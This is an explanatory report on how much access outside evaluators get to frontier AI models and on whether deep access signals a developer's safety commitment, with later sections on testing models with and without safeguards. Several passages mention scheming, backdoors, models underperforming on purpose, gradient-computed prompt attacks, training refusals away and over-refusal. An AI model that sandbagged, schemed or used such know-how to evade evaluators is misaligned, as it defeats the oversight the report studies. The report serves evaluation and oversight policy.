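# How deeply outside evaluators can examine AI models, and what that access shows about a developer's commitment

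## What access outside evaluators can be given

An external evaluator is a person or organization outside an AI developer that tests the developer's models or safety practices. The models discussed here are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Evaluators mostly want to know whether such a model could help someone do serious harm, such as designing a pathogen or breaking into a power company's network, and whether it might act against the people who run it. The quality of their answers depends partly on their skill and partly on access depth, which is how much of the model, and of the information and systems around it, the developer lets them use or see.

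Few organisations do this work. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says that the nonprofit METR has built specialised tests of whether models can do AI research on their own, and that Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. SecureBio works on biological risks. The UK and US governments have their own evaluators, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both have tested models before release, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that their tests found safety problems that the developers then fixed.

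Developers have mostly been free to decide what outside evaluators may see. Brundage and colleagues found in December 2025 that participation was voluntary and that most evaluators had the same access as an ordinary customer. Developers who granted more did so under one-off confidential contracts, and they could influence the timing of a test, its scope and what the evaluator published. Evaluators depended on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Rules have begun to appear, but the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, for example, calls for signatories to provide "appropriate" access without defining it.

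A developer can have legitimate reasons for giving outside evaluators little access. The Frontier Model Forum advises its members to share "only the minimum information necessary" and to protect training data and the model itself. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping some safety information from the public: it could help malicious actors, or it is commercially sensitive. A firm hiding an embarrassing test result could give the same reasons, and outsiders couldn't tell the difference.

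### What there is to see

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure for calculating with them. Text enters in short pieces called tokens. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) gives the example of "computation", which a model may process as "com", "put" and "ation". The model turns the tokens into numbers and passes them through many layers of calculation, and the intermediate results are called activations. The weights stay the same from one prompt to the next but the activations change, so researchers search the activations for traces of what the model is doing at a given moment. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without asking the developer.

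At the end of its calculation, the model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. A standard formula converts these scores into probabilities. The probability of token i is exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all tokens j, where z is the logit and T, the "temperature", controls how random the choice is. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and starts again. A customer sees only the tokens picked. Suppose a model would answer "yes" to a dangerous request once in a thousand tries. An evaluator who reads a hundred answers has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing that "yes", but one who can see the probabilities can read the 0.001 from a single run.

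Training sets a model's weights by repeatedly making small adjustments to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the model's output is from what the trainer wants. The gradient guides these adjustments by showing how much a small change to each weight would raise or lower the loss. An evaluator can also use gradients to calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model towards a harmful answer, instead of guessing. Fine-tuning is a further, shorter round of training that starts from an existing model and uses chosen examples.

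Developers rely on two main safeguards against harmful requests. Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches the model to turn down such requests, so its effects are in the weights. Filters are separate programs that read prompts or answers and block some of them. When a chatbot declines to explain how to culture a pathogen, a tester using it often cannot tell whether a filter stepped in, the model refused, or the model lacks the knowledge. The difference matters because someone who steals the weights does not get the filters and can train the refusals away, but adding missing knowledge is harder.

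Evaluators therefore ask for a safeguard-free version, which is a model served without its filters, its refusal training, or both. A model that never had refusal training is called a helpful-only model. Evaluators may also ask for the raw chain of thought, which is the full text of the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Customers often get a summary instead. Evaluators may also request checkpoints, the versions of a model that the developer saves during training.

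### Black boxes and white boxes

The usual terms for levels of access come from software testing and computer security, where a black-box tester runs a program and a white-box tester can also read its code. Bucknall and Trager instead sorted access to AI models by activity. A researcher may sample from a model (send prompts and read outputs), fine-tune it, inspect its internals, modify its internals while it runs, or receive what they call "meta" access, such as training data, checkpoints and facts about how the developer built it. They checked which of these kinds of access were used in 66 papers on AI safety. Five of the 15 papers on evaluation relied only on an API, an interface that lets a program send prompts automatically. None of the 25 papers on interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, relied only on an API. The 12 researchers they interviewed thought sampling was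 enough for much of the evaluation work of 2023 but warned that it might not be enough for later models.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguish four kinds of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, an evaluator designs inputs and analyses the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as token probabilities or some activations. White-box access gives the evaluator full access to weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune the model. "Outside-the-box" access provides information about the model, including code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results.

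They also described a "de facto white-box" arrangement, in which the evaluator can run any procedure that full white-box access permits but cannot copy the weights. A developer worried about theft can therefore still grant nearly full access, provided somebody builds a secure system for it. For that reason, "white-box access" here applies whether the evaluator holds the weights or works on them through such a system.

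*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) presents black-box testing as the weakest form of access to a trained model, but also the minimum that an informative audit needs, because it yields concrete evidence about the system under audit and works regardless of the system's internals. Casper and colleagues would not dispute that this is useful, but they object that there are far too many possible prompts to cover, so evaluators have to guess where to look and will miss things. An obvious example is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off.

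### Three dimensions and three levels

The box categories cover only access to the model, and evaluators need much else. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats access to the model, information about it, and time as three separate dimensions.

Information in their scheme covers the training data, the set-up in which the model will run (its standing instructions, tools and permissions), the developer's internal evaluations, and its safeguards. The developer can disclose a little or a lot about each. For internal evaluations, disclosure ranges from a bare assurance, such as a yes or no on whether the company's own results contradict the evaluator's, to the full reports and transcripts. The EU code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but evaluators have often had far less time.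 Until recently, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), evaluators often tested the final checkpoint shortly before release.

More of one dimension of access only partly makes up for less of another. Token probabilities can save time because the evaluator needs fewer samples for the same precision. But a team with only four days can make little use of extensive documentation, and even an evaluator with the whole training set will find it very hard to detect a backdoor through prompts.

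Charnock and colleagues combine the dimensions into three Access Levels.

- **AL1** is black-box access with minimal information. The evaluator can query the model before release, along with checkpoints and helpful-only versions, can read the chain of thought, and can switch the filters on and off. The developer discloses which topics and sources it left out of the training data, which dual-use topics it included, what the safety training covered, the system prompt (the standing instructions) and the model's tools. It makes assertions about its internal tests and describes its safeguards, including the design and measured performance of the filters. The evaluator has at least 20 business days.
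- **AL2** is grey-box access with substantial information. It adds fine-tuning on data of the evaluator's choosing, control over how the software picks tokens, log-probabilities (the logarithms of the token probabilities) and the filters' responses. The developer also explains its evaluation methods in detail and discloses settings for tools and data access. The minimum time stays the same.
- **AL3** is white-box access with comprehensive information. It adds full access to activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning with a loss function that the evaluator writes, and direct access to the filters. The developer hands over a detailed breakdown of its training data, complete internal reports and transcripts, the thresholds at which filters act, its safety datasets and its rules on which employees may use what. The evaluator has more than 20 business days.

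They suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for step changes or when the release decision depends on the result. In January 2026 they judged AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies and knew of no external evaluator that had piloted white-box methods on a closed model. They worked from public information, so private arrangements may have allowed more access. Even AL1 requires much more access than most evaluators had at the time.

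All three levels cover a model and documents about it, but none lets evaluators question staff or watch how the company uses its models internally. That requires employee-like access, which means access to internal systems, staff and documents comparable to that of the developer's own safety researchers. The table shows the full range.

| Level | What the evaluator has | What the evaluator can do | Place in the scheme of Charnock and colleagues |
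|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The released product, safeguards on | Test what any customer would meet, after release | Below AL1 |
| Black-box access before release | Prompts and outputs, usually through an API | Look for dangerous answers and ways round the safeguards while the developer can still change or delay the model | Part of AL1 |
| Safeguard-free version and raw chain of thought | The model without filters or refusals; its full written reasoning | Measure what the model can do when it does not refuse; look for signs that it is underperforming on purpose | Part of AL1 |
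| Grey-box access | Token probabilities, some activations, fine-tuning through an interface | Estimate rare behaviour; train refusals away; draw out hidden abilities | AL2 |
| White-box access | Activations, gradients and weights, held directly or used through a secured system | Compute attacks; alter the model's internals as it runs; search them for signs of deception | AL3 |
| Employee-like access | Internal systems, staff and documents | Follow models through training and internal use; question staff; compare stated policy with practice | Beyond AL3 |

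The order of the rows is only rough. Charnock and colleagues class helpful-only models and raw chains of thought as black-box access, because the evaluator only sends and reads text. Yet a helpful-only model will assist a malicious evaluator with a cyberattack, whereas log-probabilities from an ordinary model, which count as grey-box access, mainly endanger trade secrets, such as the model's size and parts of its design. A developer might well provide the log-probabilities first.

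Authors also use the labels differently. Brundage and colleagues count chains of thought as grey-box. Charnock and colleagues classify fine-tuning as a grey-box method, while Casper and colleagues classify it as white-box. "Grey-box access" is therefore a vague description unless it comes with a list of what the evaluator could access. A higher row also doesn't automatically include the lower ones. For example, an evaluator who works in the developer's office on a company laptop may still be unable to compute a gradient.

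### Assurance, and the worth of a promise

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) of Brundage and colleagues, a separate scale with a confusingly similar name, measure how much confidence a sceptic can place in an audit's conclusions. At AAL-1, an auditor spends weeks, or at most a few months, on one system and takes much of what the company says on trust. An AAL-2 audit takes months and relies mainly on evidence the auditor gathers directly. AAL-3 is a multiyear engagement with white-box access and authority to examine anything, and AAL-4 is continuous verification that should detect even deliberate deception by the company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

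Higher assurance requires deeper access, but access alone does not provide assurance. An evaluator who has the full weights but only three days and no plan will learn very little. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes the same point.

The public can learn about a developer from its decision to let evaluators in, apart from what the evaluators learn about the model. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed Anthropic in pledging employee-level access for outside evaluators. OpenAI signed its first agreements with evaluators in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements as a voluntary step but judged that they fell short of the pledge.

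A developer can easily promise to let outsiders test its model, whether it would keep its safety commitments at great expense or drop them as soon as they became expensive. Giving evaluators access to its model, files and offices is harder, and may be hardest for a developer with something to hide. If so, granting access would be a costly signal, an act that informs observers because less committed developers find it too burdensome. Is the depth of access a developer grants therefore better evidence of its intentions than its promise?

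## When a costly act separates committed firms from uncommitted ones

Deep access is expensive, but expense alone does not make it good evidence of a firm's intentions. A rich firm can pay for it just as easily whether it plans to keep its safety promises or drop them. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives economists' standard answer to what else a costly act needs before observers can learn anything from it. The paper studies employers who cannot tell in advance which applicants will be good workers.

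### Spence's job market

Spence's main example has two groups of workers. A Group I worker is worth 1 to the employer and a Group II worker is worth 2, but the employer can't tell them apart until some time after hiring. Before they are hired, applicants can acquire education, which doesn't make anyone more productive. An amount y of education costs a Group I worker y and a Group II worker y/2, counting time and effort as well as money.

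Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least y* units of education belongs to Group II, and so pays those people 2 and everyone else 1. Only reaching y* raises a worker's wage, so each applicant gets either no education or exactly y*. A Group I worker prefers none if 1 > 2 − y*, which means y* > 1. A Group II worker prefers y* if 2 − y*/2 > 1, which means y* < 2. For any threshold between 1 and 2, then, only Group II workers get the education, and the employer's belief is correct. Economists call this an equilibrium because nobody has a reason to change what they are doing.

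Now suppose education costs both groups y. Group I stays away only if y* > 1, and Group II signs up only if y* < 1, so no threshold separates them. Raising the cost doesn't help, because it deters both groups at the same point. Spence concluded that a signal can distinguish people only if it costs the more productive ones less, and that even then it may fail. For example, if education came only in lumps of one or three units, one unit wouldn't keep Group I out and three would cost Group II too much. Access to an AI model also comes in lumps, since an evaluator either gets a version without safeguards or doesn't.

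Spence also found equilibria in which everyone gets the educational qualification and the employer learns nothing from it. Suppose the employer assumes that anyone without the qualification belongs to Group I, and pays everyone who has it the average worth of the two groups. If the qualification is cheap enough, both groups will get it. The requirement can then last indefinitely, because nobody applies without the qualification and the employer's assumption is never tested.

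*Signalling* (Kreps and Sobel, 1994), a survey of the research that followed, sets out the standard vocabulary. A sender knows its own type and chooses a signal, and a receiver responds to it. An equilibrium is separating if each type sends a different signal, and pooling if all types send the same one. Spence's assumption about costs became the single-crossing condition, which requires that whenever a worse type would accept a larger signal in exchange for a larger reward, a better type strictly prefers that exchange. For example, a Group I worker needs a raise of at least 1 to get an extra unit of education, while a Group II worker needs only 0.5. The name comes from a graph of reward against signal. If each type has a curve joining the bargains it finds equally good, the curves of any two types cross only once.

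For AI developers, the hidden type is commitment, and the receivers are customers, regulators, investors and the public. Granting access can separate committed firms from uncommitted ones only if it costs an uncommitted firm more, or benefits it less, than a committed one.

### Four kinds of cost

Governments have the same difficulty as job applicants, since a state that threatens war often has reasons to bluff. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for leaders to make a threat or commitment believable. They can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops, or tie their hands by committing themselves so publicly that voters will punish them for backing down. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff by either method, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war likelier. Fearon acknowledged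 that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model doesn't seem to operate in every real crisis.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, extended the scheme by asking when the sender bears the cost and whether it depends on what the sender does afterwards. A sunk cost comes at the start and can't be recovered. A tied-hands cost comes later, and only if the sender breaks its word. Installment costs come later whatever the sender does, like the upkeep of a military base abroad. Reducible costs come at the start, but a sender who follows through recovers some of the value. In one of Quek's examples, a person who threatens to move out after a quarrel has already packed, which is a nuisance but would be necessary anyway for someone who really was leaving.

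Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied these four categories to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Giving outside evaluators access to a model can involve all four.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Examples from CSET | In an access grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test and evaluate models | Embarrassment for a developer that promised access and then withholds it |
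| Sunk | At the start, for good | Large investments in testing facilities | Time that lawyers and engineers spend setting up the evaluation |
| Installment | Later, in any case | Sustained verification of AI systems | Computing power and staff time throughout a long engagement |
| Reducible | At the start, partly recoverable | Investments in more interpretable models | Records and monitoring tools that the developer needs anyway to keep its promises |

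These costs differ in how well they separate committed firms from uncommitted ones. The sunk costs of an access grant fall about equally on both, since lawyers charge them the same rates. Installment costs also fall about equally on both, and Quek points out that a sender may stop paying them. A developer that can dismiss its evaluator at a month's notice has committed itself to only one month. Tied hands burden a firm more if it expects to break its word, provided somebody would notice the breach and care about it. Reducible costs also favour the committed firm, because it will go on to use the monitoring tools it has paid for.

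Audiences don't necessarily see these differences. In December 2017 Quek ran experiments with 1,707 American adults, who read that Country X was threatening war with Country Z over territory. Each participant learned that the threat involved one of the four kinds of cost, at a level of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from "costless" to "extremely costly". They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 to 6. The average ratings were as follows.

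| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Only reducible costs made the threat more believable with each increase in the cost. For the other three kinds, a small cost was no more convincing than no cost, and even a large installment cost was not significantly more convincing than none (p = 0.147). The participants were judging an imaginary country on one sentence of information, so the numbers should not be applied to AI companies. Still, a developer that grants a little access that is easy to provide may get no more credit for it than for a press release. The ratings also measure only what people believed, not whether they were right. In an earlier signalling game that Quek ran, players with strong resolve were more likely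 to sink costs, but the players on the receiving side gave way equally often with or without the signal.

### Access as disclosure

Quek's categories leave out the risk that the evaluator may find something, a cost that distinguishes access from most other signals. This cost depends on what is already there to be found, unlike a tied-hands cost, which depends on what the sender does next. The closest parallel in the older literature is a warranty. In Kreps and Sobel's example, the owner of a used car can offer to cover all repairs for up to four months. The same offer costs the owner of a sound car less than the owner of a bad one, because the owner of the sound car expects smaller repair bills.

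Access separates committed firms from uncommitted ones if the uncommitted firms have more to hide. Commitment concerns what a firm would do in the future, which an evaluator cannot inspect. But a firm that doesn't take its promises seriously has probably cut corners already. It may have left a bad test result out of a safety report, or announced a filter and then switched it off for some customers. A deeper examination is more likely to expose such things, so a firm that has cut corners risks more by allowing one.

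Giving evaluators access is therefore a form of disclosure as well as a burden on the developer, and economists have a strong result about voluntary disclosure. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) considered sellers who know and can prove the quality of their products. Suppose four used cars are worth $10,000, $8,000, $6,000 and $4,000, and their owners can prove this for free. Buyers who know only the average will offer $7,000 for a car without proof, so the owners of the two best cars prove what theirs are worth. The remaining two cars are worth $5,000 on average, so the owner of the $6,000 car does the same. Buyers then correctly infer that the one car without proof is worth $4,000. Economists call this process unravelling. If it worked perfectly for AI, observers could assume the worst about every developer that kept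 evaluators out, and no government would need to require access.

But proof usually costs something. If it costs 1.5 in the car example, the owners of the two best cars still pay for it. The owner of the car worth 6 would be left with 4.5 after paying but can get 5 by keeping quiet, so a decent car stays hidden among the bad ones. For a developer, the drawbacks of providing proof include the risk of leaks, so a respectable firm might stay silent for the same reason. Unravelling also depends on buyers knowing that the seller has the evidence. A developer that has never tested its model for deception can truthfully say that it has no results to show.

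Sellers can also choose which facts to prove. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one furnace has a lower lifetime cost. A sensible customer would wonder about the charts he left at the office. Observers can likewise wonder what a developer is leaving out when it invites specialists to test its model's knowledge of biology but lets nobody look at how the company uses the model internally.

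Developers also choose their examiners. *The Optimal Choice of Pre-Launch Reviewer* (Gill and Sgroi, 2012) models a firm that can submit a new product to a public review and choose how tough the reviewer is, with all reviewers equally expert. A tougher reviewer passes fewer products, so a pass does more to persuade buyers and a failure does less to put them off. The firm weighs the better chance of passing an easy review against the greater value of passing a hard one. Deeper access differs a little from toughness because it makes the evaluator better informed rather than more severe, so a firm with a sound product has less reason to fear it.

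In *Fear of Rejection? Tiered Certification and Transparency*, Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013) model a market in which sellers, under certain conditions, apply first to a demanding certifier that keeps its rejections secret, and try an easier one if it turns them down. A developer could similarly arrange a deep examination under a confidentiality agreement and, if that went badly, publicise a shallow one. Observers who saw only the shallow evaluation couldn't tell that the deep one had taken place.

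### The condition for separation

Signalling and disclosure can be combined in a simple condition. It uses five quantities:

- B is what a firm gains when observers believe it is committed.
- k is the part of the cost of access that both types pay alike.
- p is the chance that the evaluator finds a problem and that the finding is published.
- a is the loss a committed firm would expect if testing were certain to expose any problem it has.
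- u is the loss an uncommitted firm would expect in the same circumstances.

Granting access costs a committed firm k + p·a on average and an uncommitted firm k + p·u. The grant separates them if

k + p·a < B < k + p·u.

The left-hand inequality makes access worthwhile for the committed firm, and the right-hand one makes it not worthwhile for the uncommitted firm. Spence's 1 < y* < 2 has the same form. The two firms' costs differ by p·(u − a), which does not depend on k, so the gap widens with a higher chance of exposure but not with higher spending on lawyers or computing power. It is also plausible that u is larger than B, because a firm caught cheating loses the reputation it was trying to acquire and may also lose customers or face a lawsuit.

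Here is an invented example, in which B is 10, a is 1 and u is 12.

| What the developer grants | k | p | Cost to a committed firm | Cost to an uncommitted firm | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An interface for sending prompts | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 | Both grant it |
| Raw reasoning and a safeguard-free version | 2 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 5.6 | Both grant it |
| Employee-like access | 4 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 13.6 | Only the committed firm grants it |
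| Employee-like access, with a veto over findings | 4 | 0.3 | 4.3 | 7.6 | Both grant it |

Providing an interface costs the uncommitted firm twice as much as the committed one, but both costs are far below 10, so both firms provide it and doing so doesn't show which one is committed. The same is true of giving access to raw reasoning and a version without safeguards, although an evaluator could learn a lot about the model from them. Employee-like access costs the uncommitted firm more than it could gain, so that firm refuses.

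In the last row, the evaluator sees as much as before and is just as likely to find the problem. But the developer can now block publication, so p, the chance that the public hears about the problem, falls from 0.8 to 0.3. With k at 4, the uncommitted firm stays away only if p is above (10 − 4)/12 = 0.5, so the firms pool again. A partial veto can therefore destroy the signal, even though some findings still reach the public.

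Extra expense can sometimes make up for weak scrutiny. Suppose a firm that grants access to raw reasoning and a safeguard-free version must also pay 5 towards a public testing laboratory. The cost rises to 7.3 for a committed firm and 10.6 for an uncommitted one, so the grant now separates them. But the committed firm is worse off than under employee-like access, keeping 2.7 of its gain of 10 instead of 5.2. If p were zero, no contribution, however large, would work, because both firms would face the same cost, as Spence's two groups did in the case where education failed to separate them.

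### Who would bother to separate

Separation is possible when the condition holds, but it isn't guaranteed. Kreps and Sobel explain that signalling models tend to have many equilibria, because almost any response to a signal that nobody sends is consistent with the evidence. If observers would ignore employee-like access, no firm will grant it, so observers never learn that they were wrong to ignore it.

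Kreps and Sobel describe one remedy, the "intuitive criterion", under which receivers ask who could possibly gain from an unexpected signal. In the example, an uncommitted firm would lose by granting employee-like access even if everyone then believed it was committed, because it would give up 13.6 to gain 10. Observers who see such a grant for the first time should therefore conclude that the firm is committed.

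Whether a committed firm would want to be the first to grant deeper access depends on how much people already trust the industry. Suppose that all firms grant only an interface, and that each gets credit in proportion to the share of firms that are committed. If half are committed, the credit is worth 5, and a committed firm keeps 3.9 after the cost of the interface. It would keep 5.2 by granting employee-like access, so it has a reason to do so. If nine in ten are committed, the credit is worth 9 and the firm already keeps 7.9, so employee-like access would leave it worse off. Spence found the same pattern among workers, where the more productive group can gain from signalling only when it is a minority.

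### Testing the assumptions

The example gives every firm that grants access the full credit of 10, even when uncommitted firms grant it too. Sceptical observers would give less, with credit again depending on the share of committed firms among those that grant access. For employee-like access with a veto, if nine firms in ten are committed, the credit is worth 9 even when every firm grants access. That is more than the 7.6 an uncommitted firm loses by granting it, so the firms pool completely. If only half are committed, some uncommitted firms stop granting access until the credit is worth exactly 7.6. Committed firms then make up 76 per cent of those granting access, so observers learn something from the grant. By the same calculation, granting raw reasoning and a safeguard-free version would raise the share only from 50 to 56 per cent.

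All this works only if observers can see the terms. If they hear only that a company has given evaluators "employee-like access", they will give it the same credit whether or not the contract includes a veto. Even a committed firm is better off by 0.5 if it keeps the veto, so both types will keep it. A committed firm can solve this problem by publishing the contract. The usual excuses for silence are weak here, because the developer certainly has the document and could black out the few passages that affect security. When a developer announces an access agreement but keeps its publication terms secret, observers can reasonably suspect that the terms are restrictive.

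Real firms also come in more than two types. One that means to keep most of its promises might expect to lose 5 if exposure were certain. Employee-like access would cost it 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 8, so it would grant access, as would every firm with an expected loss below 7.5, including the fully committed one. Kreps and Sobel show that, under the single-crossing condition, types that pool are neighbours in the ranking, as they are here. Deep access would then rule out the worst firms but would not identify the best, so observers who took it as proof of full commitment would be giving too much credit.

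The assumption that B is the same for every firm is also doubtful. One uncommitted firm might hope that a good reputation will fend off a law that would hurt it more than its rivals. If being believed is worth 14 to that firm, it will accept the cost of 13.6 and hope not to be caught. Another might sell to customers who don't care about safety. If it gains only 5 from being believed, even the 5.6 cost of granting access to raw reasoning and a safeguard-free version would be enough to deter it.

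The common cost k can differ between firms too. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) raises the possibility that even well-intentioned developers cannot afford better practices, which would make beneficial development a collective action problem. A small committed firm with a k of 9.5 would pay 10.3 for employee-like access and would have to refuse. Refusal is therefore weaker evidence of bad intentions than in the two-type example, especially when the firm is small or short of money.

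Firms may also be wrong about their own flaws. Suppose an uncommitted firm thinks there is only an even chance that it has anything serious to hide. Its expected loss falls from 12 to 6, access appears to cost it 8.8, and it lets the evaluators in. A careful firm that knows how poorly it understands its own model might estimate its expected loss at 8. Access would then cost it 10.4, and it would refuse. Because granting access in part reflects a firm's confidence, giving credit for it could reward firms that avoid looking for their own faults. The evaluators may still find the uncommitted firm's problem, and the public would then learn of it from their findings, which it could not have done from the grant of access alone.

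A harder case is the firm that has kept every promise so far because doing so required little sacrifice, and that will stop when it requires more. This firm is uncommitted, but it has no more to hide than a committed one. Its u is 1 and its cost of employee-like access is 4.8, so no increase in depth will separate it from a committed firm. A single examination before a release cannot solve this, however thorough. An evaluator who stays for years might, because the firm would have to expect discovery when it broke its word. If the firm could dismiss the evaluator first, the deterrent would depend on whether anyone outside learned of the dismissal and took it as a sign that the firm was abandoning its promises.

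## Querying the model, with and without its safeguards

In the invented example above, the committed and uncommitted firms would both let evaluators send prompts to a model and lend them a version without safeguards. What evaluators can learn from prompts depends on which safeguards are on.

### Ability and safeguards are separate questions

Evaluators want to know what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should test both, because the results can combine in four ways. If a model has no dangerous abilities and refuses dangerous requests, it is probably safe to release in any form. If it has no dangerous abilities but complies with such requests, it may still be safe, but its developer needs better safeguards before building anything more capable.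 A dangerous model that reliably refuses may be safe to offer through an interface, as long as the developer protects the weights. A dangerous model that complies is not fit for release in any form.

Bowen and colleagues illustrated this with four models from 2024. To estimate ability, they used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that were bland enough that the models almost never refused them. To test the safeguards, they had a model rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a filter classed as unsafe. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both got 70 to 75 per cent of the chemistry right, but GPT-4o complied with half of the unsafe requests and o1 with only 10 to 15 per cent. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as rarely as o1 but scored only 45 per cent on the chemistry. An evaluator who counted only refusals would have rated o1 and Gemini about the same. The sample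 of 39 requests is small, and they present the results as an illustration, not as a safety assessment.

The two questions call for different versions of the model.

| Version | Filters | Refusal training | Training to follow instructions | What a refusal means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product, or pre-release interface with filters on | Yes | Yes | Yes | A filter blocked the exchange or the model declined |
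| Filters off | No | Yes | Yes | The model declined |
| Helpful-only model | No | No | Yes | Some refusal training remains, whatever the label |
| Base model | No | No | No | Very little: the model is imitating text it has read |

### With the filters on

An evaluator who tests the public product meets the same safeguards as a customer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the results therefore reflect how the system behaves in practice. If the evaluator gets a dangerous answer, other people can get it too, and the evaluator needs no deeper access to prove this. A refusal shows only that one prompt failed on one occasion. A low score is also hard to interpret, because refusals or the developer's standing instructions may have lowered it.

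A pre-release interface with the filters on has the same ambiguities, but the developer can still act on what the evaluator finds. It is also the right version for testing whether the safeguards hold. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company gives evaluators models in their public or production-ready form by default, and deeper access when an evaluation needs it. SecureBio asks developers for one version as close as possible to the product, including its tools and safeguards, and another without filters or safety fine-tuning, to see what someone who got round the safeguards would have.

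Even with all safeguards on, an evaluator using an API can sometimes work out which one caused a refusal. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested sixteen deployed configurations of AI agents on biosecurity tasks. Its scoring program first set aside the runs the provider had blocked. When a task was put to the agent directly, a second model then read the full record of the run to decide whether the tested model had declined. When the agent instead had to answer "accept" or "refuse", a fixed rule scored its decision. Refusals were inconsistent from one run to the next. This method identifies the source of a refusal, but it can't recover the answer the model would otherwise have given.

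A high refusal rate does not show that a model's safeguards are good. *RefusalBench* (2026) compared models' refusal rates with Youden's J, which here is the share of dangerous prompts a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses. A model that refuses everything scores zero. Grok 4.20 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.7, although it refused only about half as often. Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate but a J close to zero.

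### Why sampling cannot cover the inputs

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 10^100 different twenty-token prompts. Most are gibberish, but there are still too many meaningful ones to try, and Casper and colleagues warn that the evaluators' choice of prompts biases the results. A developer that knows the questions can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. SecureBio guards against this by keeping some of its questions secret and reporting only overall scores.

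Each prompt also needs many tries, because the software picks tokens partly at random. If a behaviour has probability q on each try, the chance of never seeing it in n tries is (1 − q)^n, or roughly e^(−qn), which falls to 5 per cent when qn is about 3. So an evaluator who has seen n answers without the behaviour can be 95 per cent confident only that its true rate is below about 3/n. At that confidence level, three thousand such answers rule out a rate above one in a thousand. A model that handles a billion requests would show one-in-a-million behaviour about a thousand times, but ruling out that rate would take three million answers, or 125 days of testing at 1,000 an hour. Charnock and colleagues note that rate limits, which cap how many prompts an account may send, can leave evaluators of a public product with too few answers for a statistically significant result.

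*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) compared harmful queries with 25 rewordings that kept the same meaning, and found that the phrasing also affected the probability of a harmful answer. Finding no harmful answers to one version of a question is therefore weak evidence that the model will answer other versions safely.

The same paper found, however, that combining estimates from many queries can accurately approximate the risk from untested queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each query would produce a given behaviour, such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis. The largest of these probabilities rose predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast behaviour across up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. But such forecasts are less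 reliable the more the later queries differ from the tested ones, and someone looking for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round the safeguards, will deliberately send unusual queries.

### Filters off: SecureBio and GPT-5.5

SecureBio tested two unreleased checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 between 2 and 9 April 2026. OpenAI disabled the interface's biological filters for the whole access period. The checkpoints kept their refusal training, so any refusal came from the model.

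Refusals hardly affected the results on tests of knowledge. The later checkpoint scored 52.0 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical laboratory work, and did not refuse any of them. That was SecureBio's highest score for any model, and it was higher than the score of every human expert who had taken the test. On a similar test about especially dangerous pathogens, the checkpoint refused 0.1 per cent of the questions and scored 64.7 per cent.

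Comparing it with other models was harder. Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did better on the pathogen test if one counts only the questions they answered, but Opus 4 refused more than 90 per cent of the test and GPT-5.4 refused 35 per cent. Leaving out refusals is fair only if the refused questions are about as hard as the others, and nobody can check that while the model keeps refusing. The way an evaluator scores refusals can also determine whether a model crosses a danger threshold. OpenAI set a threshold of 80 per cent on its 60-question test of the hands-on knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. GPT-5.4 scored 65 per cent before any adjustment for refusals, and 83.8 per cent when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct.

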